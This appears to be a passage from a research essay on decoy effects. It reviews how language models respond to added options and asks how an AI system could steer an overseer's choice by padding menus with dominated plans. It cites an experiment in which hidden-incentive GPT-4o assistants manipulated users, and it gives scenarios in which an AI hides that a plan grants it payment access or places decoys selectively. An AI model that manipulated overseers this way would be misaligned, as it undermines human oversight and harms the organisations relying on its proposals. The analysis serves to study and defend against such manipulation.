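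When it is hard to decide what to delete, Teppan and Felfernig proposed adding a second decoy that favours the competitor. Jeong and colleagues explain that this reduced the first decoy's effect in Teppan and Felfernig's study of choices between fighters in an imaginary tournament. With the plans, this would mean adding B′, the earlier decoy for B. In the simple count of pairwise wins, A leads B by three to two when A′ is on the menu, but adding B′ makes it four each. However, the two decoys might not affect a real overseer equally, and the menu would contain two plans that nobody should choose.

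## Do language models show the attraction effect when they choose?

The overseer choosing between plans A and B may be a language model, like those behind ChatGPT. Models already buy products, screen job applicants and grade the work of other models. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, distinguish assistance, in which a person chooses from a model's shortlist, from delegation, in which the model picks a product and the person only approves the purchase. Under delegation, a decoy would have to influence the model rather than the person.

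Decoys can reach a model by accident. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, point out that a recruiter's files may contain an applicant's old CV as well as the current one. The current CV dominates the old one if the applicant has gained experience since. An applicant could also submit a weaker second CV on purpose.

### Phones, houses and job candidates

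Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, gave models choices between two frying pans, phones, cars or properties, each with a price and a quality rating. They then added a decoy for one of the two. For each kind of product, they used about a hundred prompts with two options and over a thousand with three, covering every order of the options.

The researchers wanted to know how training affects the bias. At first, a model learns only to continue text. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of instructions and good answers, and developers often train it further using people's ratings of its answers. The table shows the change in the target's raw share, in percentage points, when the decoy was added to the menu. An increase violates regularity.

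| Model | Training after the first stage | Target is the expensive option | Target is the cheap option |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci (GPT-3) | none | −15 | −17 |
| DaVinci-002 | instructions | −13 | −8 |
| DaVinci-003 | instructions, ratings | −2 (not significant) | +8 (some products) |
| T5 | none | +2 (not significant) | −15 |
| Flan-T5 | instructions | −18 | +20 |
| Mistral | none | +3 (not significant) | −5 |
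| Mistral-Instruct | instructions | +24 (some products) | −3 (some products) |
| GPT-4 | instructions, ratings | +38 | +5 (not significant) |

"Some products" means the change was significant for some products but not others. GPT-4 sometimes declined to choose, so its prompts began with an example of an unrelated choice. With the same kind of prompt, DaVinci-003 scored 0 and +3.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces or amplifies the bias, but the table only partly supports this. They compared four tuned models with untuned versions, and only three of the eight figures for the tuned models are positive.

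The negative figures are also hard to interpret. A model that always chose the last option would score about −17, because the target comes last in half of the two-option menus but only a third of the three-option ones. The original DaVinci chose the last option almost every time, so its scores aren't evidence of repulsion. If tuning merely led such a model to use the prices and ratings instead, its score could rise from −17 to around zero without any attraction effect.

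The comparison is cleaner for Mistral. Its untuned version scored close to zero, while its tuned version scored +24 when the target was expensive. The same didn't happen with cheap targets, and the tuned model's decoy scores fell when the prompt included more examples of unrelated choices.

Flan-T5's −18 has a different cause. Without a decoy, the model already chose the target, the expensive product, almost every time, so the target's share had little room to rise. When the researchers added an inferior product that was even more expensive, the model sometimes chose that instead, and picking a dominated option is a worse problem in an overseer than the attraction effect.

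Valkanova and Yordanov found more consistent results when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played a recruiter for six jobs. For the nursing job, the target had three years of experience in clinical decisions and six in patient care, the competitor had six and three, and the decoy had two and five. The prompt described the two skills as equally important. They averaged the results over all six orders of the candidates. For GPT-4, they used 600 answers for each set of candidates, and for GPT-3.5, they read the model's probabilities directly.

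The decoy made the target more likely to get the job in all six cases with GPT-3.5 and in five with GPT-4. The exception was the mechanical engineer, where one of the qualifications was a degree, but the effect appeared there too when the decoy had the same degree as the target.

The researchers then gave the third candidate every possible combination of qualifications. When only one of the other two candidates dominated the third, the third tended to help the one that dominated it. Third candidates worse than both made little difference, as in human experiments. This is the best evidence that the models responded to asymmetric dominance and not just to a longer list.

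The target and the competitor each have nine years of experience in total, and the decoy has seven, so anyone who adds up the years can see that the decoy is worse than both. Rath and colleagues would expect people in that situation to show little attraction effect, which makes the result surprising.

Gender, an irrelevant detail, also affected GPT-3.5's choices. On average, the decoy helped the target only when both had the same gender, which the researchers indicated with "his" or "her". GPT-4 showed no such overall pattern, although its results varied more between jobs.

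Valkanova and Yordanov warned the models about the attraction effect by explaining it, giving an example and recommending ways to avoid it, but the average bias did not change significantly. With GPT-4, the warning reduced or reversed the effect for the house cleaner and the social psychologist but slightly increased it for the other jobs. Changing the description of the recruiter's role didn't reliably reduce the bias either. However, the models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not work through the comparison first.

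*A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) tested several GPT models and found attraction, repulsion, similarity and compromise effects, though the pattern across decoy positions differed somewhat from the human one. The set of options also affected the models' answers when the researchers asked for suggestions or lists of pros and cons. A decoy could therefore influence the advice a person receives, even if that person makes the final choice.

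### Newer models, but few decoys

Research on how language models choose has grown quickly, but much of it tests influences other than decoys. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model acted as a shopping agent that opened two product pages and put one product in its basket. Labels such as "best seller" shifted the choices of 30 human participants by about 10 percentage points. Some models shifted by more than 90 points in response to a label, price, rating or the order of the pages. The study didn't test decoys, because a decoy requires at least three options and the small additional test with three products wasn't designed as a decoy test.

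Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, also used pairs of matched products. They added a claim to one product, then raised that product's price until a model chose it only half the time. With each of six claims, the product was chosen at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the claims were worth between 1.6% and 21.4% of the price. The same method could measure a decoy's effect on a model, much as Crosetto and Gaudeul measured it in students buying paint.

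More direct evidence comes from Bösch, who found in 2025 that decoys influenced the purchases of agents using graphical shopping interfaces, according to *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), which itself tests other kinds of nudge. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) lists decoys among the ways to exploit AI shoppers, but the only evidence it cites on models is the mixed results from 2023.

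*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports the most precise recent experiment on added options. The researchers made almost 300,000 calls to Jev, an online model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. They asked it to label texts, such as messages to a bank. Suppose a customer writes that a new card hasn't arrived. The right label might be "card arrival" and the strongest wrong one "lost card". Under independence, adding a third label should not change the odds between these two.

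Every kind of added label changed the odds. After the researchers removed the random variation between identical calls, even a news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability typically shifted the odds enough to turn an even split into about 55 to 45, in either direction. When they padded the list to 255 options with unrelated labels, the typical shift was enough to turn an even split into 73 to 27. On average, the shift favoured the wrong label, and Jev's accuracy fell from 85% to 81%.

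A label similar to the wrong one took probability from the wrong label and so helped the right one. Rajput and colleagues call this a similarity effect rather than an attraction effect. But a similar label isn't necessarily a worse one, so the result doesn't show how Jev would respond to a dominated plan such as A′.

They also added a paraphrase of the wrong label, which works like the red bus in the earlier example. Under Luce's rule, the right label's probability should have fallen from 66% to 49%. It fell only to 64%, because most of the paraphrase's probability came from the wrong label.

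Experiments on other biases give little reason to think that newer models avoid the attraction effect by reasoning before they answer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models on six biases, including anchoring and framing. The reasoning models were no less biased in any of the four model families, and more reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that some reasoning models respond to nudges about as much as people do, but not consistently.

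Decoys could be an exception, because a model that compares the plans line by line can see that A′ is worse than A and ignore A′. *Instructed to Bias* and the hiring experiment don't show whether this happens, since they used models from 2024 or earlier and asked for short answers.

### Order effects and familiar experiments

Models often respond strongly to the order of the options, which can look like a decoy effect. Suppose a model always chooses the second plan on the list. From the list A, B, it chooses B. If the experimenter puts the decoy A′ first, the list becomes A′, A, B, and the model chooses A. The share of the target, A, rises from 0% to 100% regardless of what the plans contain.

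Real order effects can be large. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* reports that shopping agents in the mock marketplace of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) chose products from the top half of the display 77% of the time. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge which of two answers was better. Swapping the answers reversed the verdict in 55% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if the models chose at random.

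Using every order equally often prevents a preference for one position from favouring the target, but it doesn't prevent the fall from a half to a third that produced DaVinci's negative scores. The relative target share avoids that problem, because it would stay at 50% for a model that always chose the last plan. But 50% can also be misleading because, as Buecheler and colleagues warn, a model that always chooses the first option will look indifferent once the researcher averages over both orders. A decoy has little chance of swaying such a model, so researchers should also report how often a model's choice changes when only the order changes.

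A better comparison keeps A′ in third place and changes only its reliability, from 93% to 80%, so that B dominates it too. Any difference in how often the model chooses A must then come from the contents of the third plan or from random variation.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) uses a related test for models that evaluate other models' answers. It counts a reversal when a model prefers A to B with one extra answer present but B to A with a different one, while A and B stay in the same positions. Some reversals could still be random, so researchers also need to repeat identical menus, as Rajput and colleagues did.

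Another difficulty is that models' training data probably includes accounts of the famous experiments. Textbooks and blogs have retold the subscription example many times. A model might repeat the answer most people reportedly gave, or it might treat the print-only offer as a trick because the same texts describe it as one. Either answer would reveal little about how the model chooses from an unfamiliar menu.

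*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) raises this concern about models that imitate particular people. It therefore uses new studies and materials, and finds that the models' answers correlate only weakly with those people's answers (0.20 on average).

Changing the numbers may not solve the problem. Itzhak and colleagues took realistic prices from American shopping websites, but a phone priced at $130 with a quality rating of 40 still closely resembles the beers in the 1982 experiment. A test would be more convincing if it put the decoy into an ordinary task, for example as an old CV among twenty that a model has to read.

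### Does the same pattern have the same cause?

Models can make the same choices as people for different reasons. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as a practical necessity. Like people, every model chose the premium version more often when the purchase was presented as a treat.

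According to the theory that Sun and colleagues tested, people do this because thinking of a purchase as a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. The researchers could check this in ten of the models. Both changes appeared in only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type, and in 12% both went the opposite way. The experiment had no decoys, so models might still respond to decoys for human-like reasons, but the attraction effect in GPT-4 is not enough to show that they do.

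Itzhak and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from similar questions and answers in the tuning data. If so, a model could reproduce choices that people made to justify themselves or avoid effort, without having either motive.

Another possible explanation is that when all the options are in one prompt, each can affect how the model processes the others. Rajput and colleagues compared Jev with two smaller models. One scored each label separately, and adding a label barely changed its odds. The other read all the labels together, and its odds changed even more than Jev's. The models differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

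If reading the options together is the cause, scoring them separately should help. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a yes-or-no question about each label, extra labels had almost no effect on the relative scores. But picking the highest-scoring label was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than the ordinary method. Deleting A′ beforehand, as suggested earlier for human overseers, would still let the model compare A and B directly.

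## How far could an AI shift an overseer's choice by adding options?

No published experiment seems to have tested how people choose from a menu after an AI system adds inferior options to it. In decoy studies, researchers write the menus, and studies of AI influence usually test other methods, such as conversation. Any estimate of the effect on the overseer's choice between plans A and B therefore has to combine evidence from different settings.

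*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) comes fairly close to testing this. It compares AI explanations that covered only the recommended option with explanations that contrasted it with another option, the foil. When people rejected the recommendation, they were more likely to pick the foil if the explanation had mentioned it. They picked a randomly chosen foil about as often as one based on a prediction of what they would choose. An AI system can therefore draw choices to an option just by mentioning it. However, the foil drew choices to itself, whereas a decoy is meant to draw them to another option.

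### Persuasion in conversation

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how far an AI system with a hidden aim could move people's preferences. Each of the 233 participants worked through three imaginary problems, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a friend. Every problem had four options, one designed to be the best and three designed to be harmful in different ways. Participants rated the options out of ten, talked to an assistant built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

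The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three assistants. The first was neutral and had instructions to help the user. The second had a hidden incentive that gave it 100 points for steering the person to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and nothing for the best one. The third had the same incentive and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

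| Assistant | Harmful shifts, purchases | Helpful shifts, purchases | Harmful shifts, emotional problems | Helpful shifts, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden incentive | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden incentive and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

For purchases, the hidden incentive raised the rate of harmful shifts by 33 percentage points (about 27 using the abstract's slightly different figures). A harmful shift could also be a move from one harmful option to another, so this isn't the share of people who abandoned the best product. But with the hidden incentive, the promoted product's average rating also rose from 5.5 to 7.0, and the best product's fell from 6.4 to 5.8. With the neutral assistant, the best product's rating rose from 6.2 to 7.2 and the promoted product's barely changed.

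These shifts are much larger than most decoy effects, but decoys can't have caused them, because everyone saw the same four options. The assistants could flatter people, play down drawbacks and change the subject. The assistant with the list of tactics also invented information in about 4% of its messages about purchases. The experiment therefore measures persuasion in conversation with no rule against lying, and doesn't show how far a system could shift a choice by adding truthful lines to a table. But if a system can also discuss the plans with the overseer, the conversation may affect the choice more than any decoy.

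### A rough estimate

The number of decisions that decoys would change depends on three quantities:

changed decisions = number of decisions × share near indifference × rise in the target's share in those cases.

Suppose an overseer makes 1,000 decisions, and the AI system adds a decoy for its favourite plan each time. Suppose also that the overseer is nearly indifferent in 200 of them (20%), and that decoys have no effect on the other 800.

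| Rise in the target's share | Evidence for a rise of about this size | Changed decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | film posters, highlighted flights, some lotteries | 0 |
| 1 point | wine purchases in British supermarkets | 2 |
| 10 points | the 1982 experiment with pairs of numbers | 20 |

The 20% is an assumption, because nobody seems to have measured how often the people who approve AI proposals are close to undecided. Average ratings can't show this. Before the conversations about purchases, for example, the best and the promoted product were rated less than one point apart on average, but as with the drinks described earlier, individuals could have had strong preferences in opposite directions. A ten-point rise would change five decisions if the true share is 5%, and 50 if it is 50%.

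Adding a decoy may not increase the target option's share of choices at all, even when the options are described in numbers. *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) reports no decoy effect in laboratory choices between lotteries. Each lottery had three possible outcomes, which may have made it harder to see that one lottery dominated another. An overseer comparing plans on a dozen attributes could similarly miss that one plan dominates another.

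The ten-point figure may be too low for people who are undecided. The average rise of 9.2 points in 1982 covers all the students, including any with firm preferences. If decoys could sway only half of the students, the rise in that half was about 18 points, and the same rise would change about 37 of the overseer's 200 near-indifferent decisions. If decoys could sway only a fifth, the rise in that fifth was 46 points, which would change 92 decisions. Assuming a fifth for wine as well would turn its one-point rise into five points, or ten changed decisions. Twenty changed decisions is therefore not an upper limit, although the 1982 format was unusually favourable to decoys.

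The formula also measures only the net change. In the lottery experiments described earlier, a few people moved away from the target. If decoys moved 26 decisions towards the system's favourite plans and six away from them, the net change would still be 20, but 32 decisions would have changed.

### What the author of the menu controls

An AI system that compares plans can easily present them as a table of scores, the format in which Frederick and colleagues found decoys most likely to work. Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth reviewed the conditions under which context effects disappear or reverse, and grouped them into spatial arrangement, the concreteness of the attributes, and deliberation time. Whoever writes the menu decides how to arrange it and how concretely to describe each plan, so the overseer may control only how long to think about it.

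Human advisers can exploit context effects too. *Why Do People Suggest What They Do Not Want?* (Hamilton, 2003) reports three studies in which people trying to influence someone else's choice used these effects systematically. An organisation that relies on its staff to draw up options therefore already runs the risk that they will add decoys. An AI system could differ mainly in scale, since it can write thousands of sets of options and compare the results.

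#### Finding the right options to add

Even an author who knows how each added option affects the overseer may struggle to find the best combination. In *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions*, Tomlinson and Benson (2020) studied which options to add to a core set, from a pool of possible additions, to make the target the favourite core option of as many people in a group as possible. Under Luce's rule, no addition can help, because the odds between core options never change. Under three models that allow context effects or group similar options together, the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large class of problems for which nobody knows one.

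One source of difficulty is overshooting. In one of the models, each added option changes the appeal of each core option by a fixed amount. Suppose an overseer is considering three core plans. The target, A, starts with a score of 1, B has 10 and another plan, E, has −10. Each possible addition raises A by some whole number and E by twice as much, and leaves B alone. If the additions raise A by s in total, the scores become

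A: 1 + s  B: 10  E: −10 + 2s.

A beats B only if s is more than 9, and beats E only if s is less than 11, so s must be exactly 10. If the available additions are worth 3, 5 and 7, the only combination that works is 3 and 7. Adding the 5 as well makes E the favourite. Three additions allow only eight combinations, but 30 allow more than a billion.

This difficulty doesn't protect a single overseer choosing between only A and B. The problem in this model is easy in that case, because an addition that helps A more than B can't push a third plan into the lead. It becomes hard with a third core option, or with two people who respond differently. A committee might therefore be harder to steer than one person, at least for an author who wants the best possible menu.

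NP-hardness also concerns worst cases, and real menus may be easier. Tomlinson and Benson fitted the same type of model to about 97,000 insurance purchases involving 24 policies. For every pair of policies, they tried to make the less popular one the favourite by adding some of the other 22. In the model, this was impossible for about 9% of pairs. For the rest, a simple method that kept adding whichever policy helped most failed 37% of the time. Their own algorithm succeeded every time at its more thorough settings and nearly every time at its faster ones.

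Nobody showed these menus to customers, so the success rates are only as reliable as the fitted model. The added policies also didn't have to be inferior to any other option. Tomlinson and Benson find the hardness results encouraging because they show that the best malicious menu is difficult to compute. But their insurance results suggest that computation isn't much of an obstacle when the pool has a few dozen options. Learning how a particular overseer responds may be a greater obstacle.

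#### Learning how people respond

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, studied what a program could do after learning to predict people's choices. In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw after each choice whether it had earned a reward. The program set in advance which squares would give a reward on each turn, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square overall. People still chose the square the program was steering them toward 70% of the time.

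The program didn't lie about any reward, just as every line on a padded menu can be true. But it controlled what people experienced after choosing, not the options they chose from. Participants also had to learn by trial and error how often each square gave a reward, while an overseer can read the cost of each plan before deciding. The 70% result therefore shows that a program can learn to influence choices without lying, but we can't use it to predict how well a program could influence them by adding options.

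Before the test with 157 people, the researchers used the choices of 484 others to build a model of human behaviour, and trained the program against that model. The program's strategy didn't transfer well to a different kind of chooser, achieving only 55% against a standard learning algorithm. A second program, trained against that algorithm, achieved 58% against the model of human behaviour. A system that learned to influence shoppers might similarly have little success with engineers, or with an overseer that is a language model.

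Hiding the overseer's responses from the system might not remove the risk. In another task, people had to press a key for most signals and hold back for rare ones. The program controlled only when the rare signals appeared and received no information about how each person was responding. People still made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

An AI system would learn slowly from one overseer's decisions whether decoys work. Suppose that a decoy raises the target's share by ten points, but only in the 20% of cases where the overseer is nearly indifferent. Across all decisions, the share rises by two points, say from 50% to 52%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% threshold, the system would need about 9,800 menus with a decoy and as many without one. A system with thousands of overseers could pool their decisions, and it might act on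 weaker evidence. An auditor looking for signs of padding in one overseer's choices would need as much data as the system.

Data would be easier to collect on a language model, because anyone with access can give it the same menu many times, as Rajput and colleagues did.

### An overseer who can refuse the menu

Many overseers will already know what they want, and the estimate assumes that decoys have no effect on them. Others may judge each plan against something outside the menu. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* proposes that people who state an option's value in money think of market prices for similar goods, so the other options on the menu matter less. Its 22 studies support this, giving the overseer another reason to set values in dollars before comparing plans.

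An overseer can often also reject the whole list and ask for another, which most decoy experiments don't allow. In *Social inferences from choice context*, Bogard, Reiff and colleagues (2024) asked 402 people to imagine buying binoculars from an unfamiliar seller on Amazon. Some saw two pairs, and others also saw a decoy. The decoy raised the share who wanted to keep looking at other sellers from 74.5% to 83.0%. Everyone then said which pair they would choose if they did buy from this seller, and the decoy produced an attraction effect, raising the target's share from 72% to 84%.

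The seller could still lose sales of the target. If the people willing to buy had the same preferences as everyone else, the share of all participants buying the target would fall from 18% (25.5% × 72%) to 14% (17.0% × 84%). Similarly, if an AI system adds options, more overseers might prefer A to B, but fewer might approve either.

People seemed to go elsewhere partly because the decoy made them distrust the seller. In another experiment, Bogard and colleagues showed 552 people a list of internet plans and asked them to write down their thoughts, then sort them into ready-made categories. When the list included a dominated plan, 63% indicated that the company was trying to sell the plan that dominated it, and 25% that it was trying to sell the dominated plan itself. The categories may have suggested these motives to some people, but average distrust also rose from 4.5 to 6.2 on an 11-point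 scale. Adding a faster, more expensive plan did not increase distrust, so people were reacting to the inferior plan and not just to a longer list.

The reaction also appeared when real money was involved. Before a game in which they could entrust money to a partner, 149 people saw work offers from two possible partners. One had offered two deals, and the other had offered the same two plus a dominated one. Only 29% chose the partner who had included the dominated deal.

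Distrust is an unreliable safeguard because it depends on why people think the bad option is there. When a temporary discount explained why one internet plan dominated another, people trusted the company as much as they did when there was no dominated plan. Bogard and colleagues also expect less distrust when people know that a random or algorithmic process sets the prices. Many overseers may likewise assume that an AI system simply came across A′ while searching for plans.

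That assumption may often be correct. Bogard and colleagues cite research on insurers' menus of high- and low-deductible health plans, where about half of the firms included a dominated plan. Such a plan could be a sales tactic or an accident of pricing, so finding one doesn't prove that anyone meant to influence the choice. Even when people do notice an attempt at influence, it can still work, and Hamilton found that under certain conditions a tactic can be more effective when people believe someone is trying to influence them.

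### Does it matter if the plans are nearly equal?

A decoy may seem harmless if it affects only overseers who are nearly indifferent, because they lose little by choosing the slightly worse plan. Suppose an overseer values each point of reliability at $2,900. After costs, B is worth $186,500 and A is worth $185,500, so choosing A loses $1,000. If the decoy changed 20 of 1,000 decisions this way, the total loss would be $20,000, less than the cost of carrying out B once.

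This reasoning fails if the menu leaves out something important. Suppose A also gives the AI system permanent access to the organisation's payment accounts, and the overseer would count this as a $50,000 disadvantage if the table mentioned it. The listed figures still make the plans look almost equal, but A is $51,000 worse. If the same is true each time, the 20 changed decisions cost about $1 million in total.

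In this example, the missing attribute causes more of the loss than the decoys do. Without decoys, the overseer would choose A in about 100 of the 200 near-indifferent cases and lose $5.1 million. Decoys raise those figures to 120 cases and $6.1 million. Deleting the decoys would save $1 million, but listing the payment access would save nearly all of the $6.1 million, because the overseer would then see that B is clearly better.

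The purchase problems in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues included a realistic example of such a cost. One product met the user's needs and was initially cheaper than the best option, but its required subscription eventually took the total over the user's budget. A table listing only initial prices would contain no false figures but still make this product look like a bargain.

An overseer can also be nearly indifferent because they don't know how much reliability is worth. Suppose the overseer thinks a point of reliability is equally likely to be worth $1,000 or $5,000. The average is $3,000, so A's ten extra points seem worth exactly their extra cost of $30,000. But A is actually either $20,000 worse than B or $20,000 better. If the system has no information about which is true, the decoy's gains and losses cancel out on average. If it has that information and adds a decoy for A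 only when A is worse, every decision the decoy changes loses $20,000. Twenty such decisions lose $400,000, even though every figure on the menu is true and the overseer was undecided each time.
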